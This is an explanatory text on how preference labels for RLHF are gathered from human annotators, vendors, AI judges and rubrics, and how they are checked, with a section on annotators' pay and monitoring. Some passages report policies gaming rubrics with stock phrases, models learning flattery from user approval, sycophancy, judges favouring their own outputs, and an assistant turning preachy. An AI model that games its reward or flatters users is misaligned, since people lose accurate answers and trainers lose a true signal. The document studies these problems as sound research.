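Three to five people independently judged each of NVIDIA's comparisons. With 6,400 annotators, that comes to only about 20 to 30 judgments per person, counting only the comparisons NVIDIA kept. Anthropic's 20 busiest workers must have made thousands each. People who do that much work become practised, and a developer can talk to all of them, but their habits also have a large effect on the data. With thousands of annotators, each person has little effect, and the data depend more on the written instructions.

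### What to tell them

Anthropic largely let its workers decide what "helpful" meant. Bai and colleagues hoped that varied opinions and the wisdom of the crowd would be as valuable as a smaller dataset with stricter checks. They gave workers some guidance through a pop-up window, a page of worked examples and a daily group chat. In one example, a user asks what it costs to fly from Dallas to Atlanta. A response that quotes $317 for a particular date is terrible, because the model couldn't know the fare. A good response admits that it has no current prices and estimates a few hundred dollars.

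The team also told workers that lying isn't helpful and warned them that the model invented websites. Workers still often preferred responses with links that didn't work. Clicking a link is about the easiest way to check a response, so a written warning evidently isn't enough to make people check.

When workers were trying to provoke harmful behaviour, Anthropic asked them to choose the more harmful response rather than the better one. The conversation then continued from that response, which let workers draw out the most harmful behaviour they could. Bai and colleagues later advised against this method for training a harmless assistant, because the conversations covered bad behaviour thoroughly but weren't ideal for teaching good behaviour.

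OpenAI wrote longer instructions, with definitions of helpful, truthful and harmless and rules for conflicts between them. It told annotators to put helpfulness first while collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Even in the evaluations, a much more helpful response could win if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical advice. For borderline cases, annotators had to ask themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant.

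At first, Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators whether a response was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about what somebody would do with the text, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the response contained violent content.

HelpSteer3 gave annotators even more detailed guidelines, which put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and used length and complexity mostly to break ties. In one example, the user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. A response that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong should beat one that names England but gets the date and city right, because the user asked about the winner. Annotators could use a search engine but not an AI model. Those judging code also had to consider whether it had enough comments, and those judging responses in languages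 other than English had to penalise any written in the wrong language.

The guidelines also tell annotators to skip certain prompts, including any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so an annotator would have to skip the tenant's question about the missing deposit. These exclusions keep a company from recording amateur opinions on serious matters, but a reward model trained only on this data gets no direct evidence of what a good answer to these requests looks like.

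It's hard to say how much the extra detail improved the labels, because HelpSteer3 also had different annotators, better models and stricter filtering than the 2022 projects. Detailed rules do change whose judgment the data contains, because an annotator who follows them closely applies priorities that the developer chose.

### What form the answer should take

The simplest approach is to ask annotators which of two responses is better. Answering takes one click and the result fits the Bradley-Terry loss exactly, but it doesn't show how strong the preference was, so many developers ask for that too. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's RLHF textbook, distinguishes scales with an odd number of steps, which have a tie in the middle, from scales with an even number, which force a choice. Anthropic's scale had eight steps. HelpSteer3's had six, from "much better" for one response to "much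 better" for the other.

A tie button lets annotators say when they can't choose between two responses. But the standard loss requires a preferred response, and annotators may use the button to avoid difficult comparisons. Removing it doesn't give them a preference they didn't have. Anthropic told workers to click near the middle of the scale if two responses were equally good or both had serious problems, and then left out every comparison with the weakest preference strength, so its scale in effect included a tie. NVIDIA told annotators who thought two responses were equal to lean slightly towards the shorter one. This always produces an answer, but sometimes the answer reflects the guidelines' preference for brevity.

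Developers don't always use the strength they collect. Apart from dropping the weakest preferences, Anthropic treated all comparisons alike. Wang and colleagues used strength to train a generative reward model to predict what the annotators recorded. Its penalty for a wrong prediction is

|ĥ₁ − h₁| + |ĥ₂ − h₂| + |ŝ − s|,

where h₁ and h₂ are the annotators' helpfulness scores for the two responses, from 1 to 5, s is the position on the six-step scale, and the hats mark the model's predictions. Suppose annotators judged the first response "better", which is step 2. Predicting that the second is "slightly better" (step 4) costs 2 points, while predicting that it is "much better" (step 6) costs 4. A plain choice between two responses would count both simply as wrong.

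People use the steps of a preference scale differently. In HelpSteer3, annotators from Scale AI most often chose "better", while those from Translated, another vendor, mostly chose steps near the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgments, or that the prompts in other languages were easier and produced smaller differences. "Slightly better" may therefore not mean the same thing from one vendor as from another.

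#### Ranking more than two responses

Ranking several responses produces more comparisons from each prompt than choosing between two. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give six pairs and nine give 36. An annotator who judged those 36 pairs separately would have to read 72 responses, counting repeats, instead of nine.

The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses contain less information than 36 separate judgments would. Nine responses can be ordered in 9!, or 362,880, ways, so identifying one order takes about as much information as 18.5 yes-or-no answers (the base-2 logarithm of 362,880). Once an annotator has put A above B and B above C, the pair of A and C adds nothing. A ranking also can't record inconsistent preferences. An annotator judging pairs separately might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which would be a sign to the developer that the choice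 was close. Rankings also don't show how much better one response is than another.

#### Ratings, reasons and rejecting both

Annotators can also rate each response separately. OpenAI's annotators gave each one an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about its faults before ranking the set. Unlike a ranking, ratings can show that every response to a prompt was bad, or that a response was accurate but hard to follow. But one person's 4 may be another's 5, and two good responses often get the same score even when an annotator would prefer one of them. A developer can turn ratings into pairs by matching the highest-rated response with a lower-rated one, as UltraFeedback did with ratings from an AI model. Lambert reports that developers commonly train on relative judgments and keep ratings as supplementary information.

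HelpSteer3 collected both scores for individual responses and comparisons between them. Annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including correctness and clarity, and could call one response "much better" than another only if its helpfulness score was at least 2 points higher. A record that breaks this rule suggests that the annotator made a mistake or wasn't paying attention.

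The guidelines also asked annotators to explain their judgments, in 50 to 250 words on the helpfulness of each response and 10 to 50 on the preference. One comparison could therefore require 110 to 550 words. Writing these explanations takes specialists a lot of time, but the developer can learn something from them about what the labels measure. Wang and colleagues searched the explanations of preferences for typical words and found terms related to correctness in 49% of them, and in 62% of those for science and mathematics. About 31% mentioned length or detail.

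These reasons are only rough evidence of what annotators were thinking. The guidelines dictated the form of the first sentence and banned lists and the first person, and people can justify a quick impression after the fact. The length of the reasons also varied by vendor, averaging 228 characters for general prompts and 144 for prompts in other languages.

HelpSteer3's annotators could also answer that neither response was valid. Without this option, they would have to choose between two badly wrong answers, and the model would be trained to produce the less bad one. NVIDIA removed any comparison that even one annotator had marked this way, so the dataset lost prompts that the models couldn't handle. For some of these prompts, it would be better to have someone write or edit a good response. Anthropic gave its Upwork freelancers an editing button late in the project and stored the edited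 version as the preferred response.

#### Feedback from users

Companies can also collect judgments from the people who use their products, typically with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These users have real problems to solve and know what they wanted, and their ratings cost almost nothing to collect. But each rating applies to a single response, while the Bradley-Terry model and DPO need pairs of responses to compare. Researchers have developed other methods for individual ratings, including Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains a model directly on responses labelled good or bad.

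Some companies occasionally show users of their products two responses and ask them to choose one. Lambert gives an example from ChatGPT in which the two were so close in content that OpenAI would have learned very little from the choice. Companies sometimes train on such choices and sometimes use them only to compare models.

Users who rate a model's answers haven't read any guidelines and usually don't explain their ratings. They may also differ from users who don't rate answers, and a thumbs-down could mean that the answer was wrong, too long or just unwelcome. Training on user approval can teach a model to flatter people.

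### Whether the prompt writer should be the judge

At Anthropic, the person who wrote the prompt also chose the response. This helps when a request is personal or vague, because only the writer knows what they meant. OpenAI's annotators had to infer what customers meant and skip prompts that were too unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator's reading may have differed from what the customer wanted.

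Using a separate judge may reduce sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter its user. Someone who has just argued for an opinion may be more likely than a stranger to prefer the response that supports it. Lambert credits this argument to a question from the researcher John Schulman.

Conversations are harder to collect with a separate judge, however. The writer needs to see a response before sending the next message, so the judge would have to be available throughout. HelpSteer3 avoided the problem by taking existing conversations and asking annotators to judge only the last response. NVIDIA didn't want to keep ChatGPT's earlier replies, so it had other models rewrite them, and some users then appeared to react to things the model hadn't said. The team read roughly a hundred of these conversations and decided that such mismatches were rare enough to accept.

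Large commercial projects now also separate prompt writing from response review. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida who works evenings for Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train AI. Her team of 40 writes prompts from fictional cases, such as a request for the developmental history of a pupil who needs a special education plan, and another team reviews the responses. This suits tasks with professional standards that any qualified social worker could apply. A stranger is at more of a disadvantage when judging a wedding toast or advice about a friend.

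### Buying data from a vendor

A developer that doesn't employ its own annotators buys annotations from a vendor such as Scale AI. According to Lambert, a typical contract runs for six weeks, with data arriving in weekly batches, and a smaller one costs about $500,000. The two sides agree on detailed instructions before collection starts, and the developer has to reserve people with scarce skills, such as mathematicians and programmers, weeks in advance.

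The developer uses the first weeks for calibration. It examines the early batches to find where annotators misunderstood the task or where its own instructions were unclear, then asks for changes. It should expect to throw away a larger share of these batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

This schedule only works if the developer can train on each batch as soon as it arrives. A team new to the method may still be fixing its software when the last batches come in, and by then annotators may have spent weeks comparing responses from a model the team no longer trusts. The team can't always delay the work, because the vendor has already assigned its annotators to other customers. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never contributed to a finished model.

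Buyers have other complaints. Vendors put large or famous customers first and offer discounts on initial batches to attract new ones. Some delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Standard contracts often forbid customers to publish what they make with the data. This is probably one reason that, according to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 comes with all of its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it.

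### The move to highly paid professionals

In 2022, Anthropic aimed to pay its workers well above California's minimum wage. OpenAI surveyed its annotators, and the 19 who replied generally thought their pay was fair. AI companies have since begun hiring much more expensive people. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news site's article about people who train AI to replace them, this is because chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but weren't reliable enough for professional work. No program can check a financial analysis, so companies now pay professionals to describe good work in writing.

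Mercor is the best-known example. Infobae's *La revolución laboral de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the company was paying around 30,000 specialists about $2 million a day, at an average of more than $95 an hour and up to $375 for fields such as radiology. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* lists up to $250 an hour for a dermatologist, $150 for a poet and $45 for a video editor. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that the daily total for 30,000 people had passed $4 million by August.

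These hourly rates don't usually add up to a full-time income. Two million dollars a day divided among 30,000 people is $67 each, or about 42 minutes of work at $95 an hour. This average implies that many people have little work on any given day, though some do far more. Kozak earns as much from 20 hours a week at Mercor as from 40 hours of social work.

#### Cancelled projects and unpaid time

A worker whom 凤凰网 calls Katya lost her job in content marketing as AI took over much of the field, and joined a Mercor project with several hundred others. They wrote prompts, ideal responses and lists of criteria for a company that managers called only "the client". The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a manager announced it was over. She had been counting on the money for the first and last months' rent on a flat. When she signed the contract for Mercor's next offer,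 on a Sunday evening, the introductory meeting was scheduled for 45 minutes later.

Other workers report similar experiences. Bianet, a Turkish news site, interviewed a man who had worked for the Russian company Yandex for two years when his team of 30 learned by email that their project had ended. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that Mercor contractors accused the company of dismissing them and then offering them other work at a much lower rate. The way developers buy data partly explains this. If a contract lasts six weeks and the model's weaknesses change with every round of training, few developers will need the same experts all year. Longreads quotes the journalist Josh Dzieza's bleaker view that each kind of job will last only until machines can imitate it.

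Annotators also complain about unpaid hours. A communications specialist told Bianet that a client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. The project's workforce tripled at the same time, and her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks. She spent much of the remaining time refreshing the page, hoping to find a task. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, also covers unpaid waiting and training, although it notes that workers value the flexibility.

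Bianet reports that in April 2026 Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that it left waiting time unpaid, monitored workers' screens, caused psychological harm by exposing workers to disturbing material, and treated workers as contractors when they should have been employees. Its competitor Surge AI faces lawsuits over pay and employment status. In November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that the annotation company Sama was closing down.

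The vendors' own descriptions are more reassuring. For HelpSteer3, Scale AI said it based pay on skills and local living costs, showed rates openly, and had specialists to handle disputes and a hotline for anonymous complaints. Translated said its active annotators earned at least their local minimum wage and that it limited new sign-ups so people wouldn't spend unpaid time competing for work. If Translated keeps to that limit, it should prevent the kind of overcrowding that Bianet's interviewee described.

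#### Monitoring

Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software. A spokeswoman told Mint that the company uses it to confirm that people are working during the hours they bill and aren't using AI to judge AI, which the company has caught some of them doing. This is a problem for developers because they pay a specialist's rate but get a chatbot's opinion. NVIDIA's vendors also took steps to prevent annotators from using AI this way.

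But monitoring creates records that somebody can steal or misuse. After a security breach at Mercor in 2026, contractors filed at least seven lawsuits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). They allege that the breach exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of their computers, and that Mercor shared monitoring data with clients. Mercor said it "strongly" disputes the "speculative claims", complies with the law and acted quickly to address the breach. Meta suspended its work with the company while it investigated. In October, Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026) reported that Scale AI had also faced accusations of spying on its AI trainers.

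Working conditions probably affect the labels, although little research measures this directly. Anthropic found that workers on piece rates got through conversations faster. An annotator who loses pay by running over time has a reason to skip the search that would expose a false claim, and the resulting label looks the same as a careful one. When a project ends suddenly, the developer loses people who had learned its guidelines and has to calibrate a new group.

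## Using AI judges and written criteria to produce labels

A developer can also have a language model, called an AI judge, compare the responses. The judge costs cents per comparison and applies whatever criteria the developer writes. People can then spend their time writing the criteria or checking the judge's work.

### How a judge produces a label

The judge receives a text that contains instructions, the prompt and two responses numbered 1 and 2, and ends just before the verdict. The developer calculates the label from the judge's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token. If these are 0.60 and 0.20, dividing 0.60 by their sum, 0.80, gives a 75% preference for response 1. The developer can keep the 75% as a "soft" label or record only that response 1 won.

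Soft labels need a small change to the Bradley-Terry loss. If p is the judge's preference for response 1, the loss becomes

loss = −p log σ(r₁ − r₂) − (1 − p) log σ(r₂ − r₁).

The loss is lowest when σ(r₁ − r₂) equals p, so a 75% label pushes the two scores 1.1 points apart and no further. With an ordinary label, p is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

AI judges often favour a response because it appears first or second. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) therefore ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. If a judge prefers response A with probability 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the label for A is 0.65. Showing each pair once in random order takes half as many judge calls. Position then favours neither side across the whole dataset, but it can still make individual labels wrong.

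### Written principles in Constitutional AI

The method comes from Anthropic, which had previously used human workers to compare responses for both helpfulness and harmlessness. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness but used a model to make all 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. Human guidance on harmlessness came from 16 written principles, which the team called a constitution, and a few worked examples.

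The team first had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful responses, and trained a new model on the rewrites. The new model wrote two responses to each of many prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. A judge received the conversation, both responses and one principle drawn at random. One principle was to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Varying the principle produced a more robust reward model than using the same one every time.

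The team also tried letting the judge reason in writing before it answered. The reasoning usually committed the judge to one response, so its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on them gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked best. With a 60% label, the loss is lowest when the two responses' scores are only 0.4 points apart, so no single comparison can separate them by much.

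Workers rated the resulting assistant as more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels, and it was almost never evasive. The human labels came from a period when Anthropic's instructions encouraged evasive answers, while workers in the final test had instructions to prefer responses that explained their objections, so the result doesn't show that the judge was better than people at the same task. Written principles still had a practical advantage, because the team could change what it asked for without collecting new human labels.

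Training too long on these labels made the assistant preachy. It lectured people and responded to hostile prompts with phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for." Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

### UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback was the first public set of AI labels to become widely used. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took about 64,000 prompts from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

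To make the scores consistent, the team gave GPT-4 a written description of what each score meant, showed it all four responses to a prompt at once, and required a reason for each score. The team then averaged each response's four scores and compared the averages to produce about 340,000 preference pairs. A reward model trained only on these pairs predicted human choices on four other datasets 66.8% of the time, compared with at most 60.1% for the earlier open models that the team tested on all four.

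### How AI labels compare with human ones

Lee and colleagues made the most direct comparison of AI and human labels. They took existing human comparisons, had Google's PaLM 2 label the same pairs, and trained one policy on each set of labels. People preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the starting model 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful conversation. They preferred the policy trained on human labels to the starting model 73% and 64% of the time. When people compared the two policies directly, they did not significantly prefer either. On prompts meant to provoke harmful responses, 88% of responses from the policy trained on AI labels were harmless, compared with 76% from the one trained on human labels.

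For summaries, the judge matched the human labels 78% of the time. Two people agree on 73% to 77% of comparisons in the same dataset, but these figures aren't quite comparable, because Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on pairs where the annotator was confident. Smaller models matched the human labels less often, at 73.8% for a mid-sized PaLM 2 and 62.7% for the smallest.

Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs, with ties allowed, so random guessing would match a student's choice about a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time, slightly more than the students agreed with one another. The team also used GPT-4 to compare its finished chatbot with other models on three tests. The chatbot's average win rate was 67% according to GPT-4 and 64% according to people, but GPT-4's figure was 11 points below the human one on one test and 15 points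 above it on another.

AI judges were attractive mainly because they cost less than people. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) estimated that an AI judgment cost about $0.05, compared with $0.75 for a person who spends three minutes on it at $15 an hour.

Judges have improved a great deal since then, especially at comparing two answers when one is objectively right. On JudgeBench, which tests this, GPT-4o picked the right answer 59.8% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, reached 86.2%. Judging is easier still when the judge can see a reference answer. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) had a cheap Gemini model and a more expensive one mark 1,176 answers this way, and the two agreed on 97.6%. When the researchers checked the 28 disagreements,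 the cheap model was wrong in 15 and the expensive one in 13. They didn't check the answers on which the models agreed, so they would have missed any errors that both made.

The way a developer questions an AI judge also affects the labels it produces. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) compared AI and human labels on 1,000 examples sampled from tests of summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness. The AI labels matched the human labels more often when they came from comparing the judge's separate scores for each response than when the judge was asked which response it preferred.

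### Skywork-Reward-V2: people guide the judges

Lee and colleagues also tried combining human and AI labels and saw no improvement over human labels alone. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, got much more from the combination by giving people and models different jobs. They started with 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, nearly all containing text written by models, and set out to find and correct the bad labels. The first stage worked like this:

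1. Language models described each pair, noting the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a user would want from the answer, and how to judge it.
2. Annotators verified a small "gold" set with these descriptions in view. They had to look up facts with a search engine and have code run. They could consult AI models, but had to make the final decision themselves.
3. The team trained a reward model on a "silver" set that AI judges had labelled, and tested it on the gold set.
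4. The reward model's errors determined which pairs to label next. For every gold pair it got wrong, the system retrieved the eight most similar pairs from the unverified pool. For a pair it got right with probability p, the system retrieved 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is four at 60% confidence and one at 90%.
5. Several AI judges labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar gold pairs and their human labels in view as examples. Each judge answered several times, and the system combined the answers within each model and then across models.

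Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. According to the paper, people fully verified fewer than 500,000 of them, and the weekly rate it gives suggests the number was roughly 100,000.

The second stage used no people. The team did not relabel a pair if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with its existing label. Otherwise, the AI judges chose the label, again with gold examples for reference. The team also trained a reward model on only the human-verified pairs and used it as a further check on which labels to trust. This left 26 million pairs.

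A reward model used to filter labels could let its own mistakes through, so the team had people check samples of the filtered labels. The checkers agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models kept and 92% of those that the models reversed. With two older reward models, they agreed with 71% of the kept labels and 60% of the reversed ones.

#### Quality against quantity

Liu and colleagues tested the value of curation on an early version of their dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting data brought almost no improvement. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on only 290,000 curated pairs (1.8% of the total), beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

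Most of the improvement depended on human guidance. After eight rounds, the reward model's average benchmark score was 72.2 with uncurated data, 74.2 when reward models and AI judges filtered the data without human guidance, and 79.0 with the full method. Reversing the rejected labels instead of discarding those pairs raised the full method's score to 83.0.

Human annotators also needed help. Those who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the starting score of 71.0 by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had the written descriptions, and 3.2 when they could use search engines and AI models as well. Much of the apparent value of human judgment here comes from people having time and tools to check.

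The team also relabelled the gold set in different ways and measured how often the new labels matched the originals:

| Method | Objective choices | Subjective choices |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI judges with human curation and similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

This comparison favours the mixed methods, because the original labels also came from people using AI tools. The ablations are better evidence, since they measure the reward model on outside benchmarks. The improvement also carried over to policy training, where policies based on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 40.9 on four chat tests with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model and 34.4 with the better of two older ones.

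It's less clear that AI judges would still need this much human guidance. Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to run the strongest reasoning models over the whole dataset, and today's leading models are much better than any they used.

### Rubrics: a separate list of criteria for each prompt

Sixteen general principles can't describe a good answer to every question. A rubric is a written list of criteria for the response to one particular prompt. A specialist can write it, and so can a model. A judge then checks the response against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

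reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, point out that a program that checks a mathematics answer is the special case with a single criterion.

Here is an invented rubric for the tenant whose landlord has kept the deposit. Response A, the chosen answer from the earlier example record, advises asking for an itemised list by a certain date and then going to small claims court. Response B, the rejected answer, discusses damage and photographs. Response C only asks where the tenant lives.

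| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks where the tenant lives, or explains that the law depends on it | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Advises asking for an itemised list of deductions | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Names a next step if the landlord doesn't reply | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes no unsupported claim about the law | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Suggests a date for the reply | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | | 10/15 = 0.67 | 2/15 = 0.13 | 7/15 = 0.47 |

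An ordinary preference label would record only that A was preferred to B. The rubric also rewards improvements on A, because adding a question about the country would raise the reward from 0.67 to 1.

#### Results from 2025 and 2026

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical prompts, and did the same for science. Larger models wrote the rubrics after seeing a reference answer to each question. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged 16 responses to each prompt during training. Compared with having the judge mark each response out of ten, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written criteria, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

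The HealthBench gain may be partly due to the judge, since GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training rewards and the test scores. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond depends less on the judge, because that test has fixed answers.

In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues varied who wrote the rubrics. They trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
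|---|---|
| Mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Mark out of ten, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Models can therefore write rubrics about as useful as people's, at least in this setting, if they have a good answer to work from, which still takes expertise to produce. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, worked less well than rubrics for individual prompts.

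The weights mattered less than you would expect from the formula. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional didn't lower the score. The most successful method overall gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one mark out of ten. This avoids setting weights by hand but makes it harder to tell why a response scored as it did.

Later work has applied rubrics beyond medicine. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of projects, covering creative writing, legal judgment and long research tasks. In one project, rubrics written by experts improved models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, including on agent tests that the training hadn't covered. Developers also use rubrics to choose which preference pairs to keep for DPO. In an experiment with models that handle images, this filtering raised scores, while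 filtering by outcome alone lowered them.

#### Missing criteria and gaming

A rubric measures only what its writer thought to include. In the invented example, a response could meet all five criteria and earn the full reward of 1 even if it also suggested posting the landlord's home address online.

Rubrics written by models are particularly prone to such gaps. Chen and colleagues report that replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved judges' accuracy by 27% on average across 1,147 comparisons. The models' rubrics concentrated on surface features such as format and length and neglected whether a task was feasible or safe. Giving the models more computing time didn't solve the problem. These findings seem to conflict with the HealthBench result, perhaps because the best model-written rubrics there drew on reference answers, while Chen and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases.

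A bad rubric can be worse than none. In another experiment in the survey, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 55.6% to 42.9% when it used rubrics that a model had written without special care. That is below the 50% expected from guessing, so these rubrics led the judge towards the wrong answers.

During training, the policy can learn to exploit even a good rubric. It might open every legal answer with "the law depends on your country" without adjusting its advice, and a lenient judge would give it the five points. To prevent this, some researchers train a dedicated checker on human-labelled examples, so that it is harder to fool than a general-purpose judge. During training of the research agent DR Tulu, the system adds negative criteria whenever it detects a new trick. For programming tasks, StitchCUDA combines the rubric with a test of whether the code runs correctly, so code that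 only looks right earns nothing overall.

Rubrics also become less useful as the policy learns to meet their criteria. Once all the policy's responses meet a criterion, it adds the same amount to every score and no longer helps distinguish between responses. One remedy is to periodically compare the current policy's responses with those from a reference model and write new criteria for the differences.

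### The limits of AI judges

An AI judge may favour responses that it wrote itself, which researchers call self-preference. This is possibly because a model gives a high probability to text resembling its own and scores familiar text more generously. UltraFeedback is open to this bias because GPT-4 graded responses from 17 models, one of which was GPT-4. High scores for GPT-4's responses wouldn't prove self-preference, since GPT-4 was probably the strongest of the 17 models.

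To measure self-preference, a developer needs people to judge the same pairs as the AI judge. If people choose the judge's own responses 60% of the time and the judge chooses them 70% of the time, the ten-point gap is evidence that the judge favours itself. A developer can reduce this risk by using a judge from a different model family, or by combining several judges as Liu and colleagues did. Self-judging doesn't always spoil the training, however. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and people still preferred the trained version 66% of the time.

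A judge's errors also carry over into its labels, including any tendency to favor long or elaborately formatted answers. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines a judge's bias as any difference between its probability of preferring a response and the probability that a person would. Collecting more labels from the same judge doesn't reduce this difference, though extra labels do help when mistakes are independent. If people choose the better response 70% of the time and err independently, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But a judge that always prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one will make the same mistake each time it compares them.

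Defenders of AI judges reply that human labels are unreliable too. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias. The noise is very high in some fields. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) reports that experts' ratings of how well AI responses handled boundaries had an intraclass correlation of 0.087, meaning that differences between the responses accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the ratings. The experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

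Disagreement among experts weakens the case for treating any single expert's label as the truth, but it doesn't make an AI judge's label correct. A judge can give the same verdict every time on a question that divides experts, and the dataset will then make the answer look more settled than it is.

### When to use which

AI judges are the better choice when there is a reference answer or a list of specific criteria, and when the developer needs more labels than people could supply. They also suit much of mathematics and programming, where Liu and colleagues found them more reliable than non-specialist annotators. Lambert advises newcomers to start with AI feedback and expects larger projects to add human data eventually.

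Human labels are worth paying for when they are meant to capture what people like, when a mistake could do serious harm, or when nobody has tested the AI judge on that kind of prompt. Lee and colleagues recommend trained experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment. People should also label the examples that a developer uses to test its judge, since another model might make the same mistakes as the judge.

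Most developers can afford both human and AI labels. For planning, Liu and colleagues use prices of $0.50 for a human label and $0.05 for an AI label made with human examples. At those prices, $50,000 buys either 100,000 human labels or a mixture of 50,000 human labels and 500,000 AI labels. Their ablations suggest that the mixture is better if the human labels are made carefully and used to guide the AI labels.

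## Checking labels for error and inconsistency

Most preference labels have no answer key, so a developer has to estimate how many are wrong. It can do this by measuring how often judges agree with one another and with their own earlier answers.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two judges choose the same response. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of a sample of about 320 comparisons. OpenAI's trained annotators for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and an unscreened group did so 77.3% of the time. These figures don't show that OpenAI's annotators were better, because Anthropic compared workers with researchers rather than with other workers, and its small sample leaves a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

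Two people who flip coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each answer. If two annotators agree 80% of the time and each picks the first response in half of all cases, p_e is 50% and kappa is 0.6. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

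Kappa can be low even when people almost always agree, if one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two people check 100 responses for threats. Both flag the same 2 responses, one flags 3 more, and the other flags a different 2. They agree on 95% of the responses, but they would be expected to agree on 91.4% by chance, so kappa is only 0.42. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) reports this pattern in real data, with 95% agreement and only moderate kappa, and advises researchers to publish both numbers.

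Ordinary kappa treats "better" against "much better" as a complete disagreement. Weighted kappa counts large differences more heavily than small ones. The version that NVIDIA used for its HelpSteer datasets squares the differences:

κ_w = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the average squared difference between two annotators' ratings of the same comparison. D_e is the average squared difference after pairing each of one annotator's ratings with every one of the other's. Here is an invented example on HelpSteer3's scale, which runs from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and has no zero:

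| Comparison | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |

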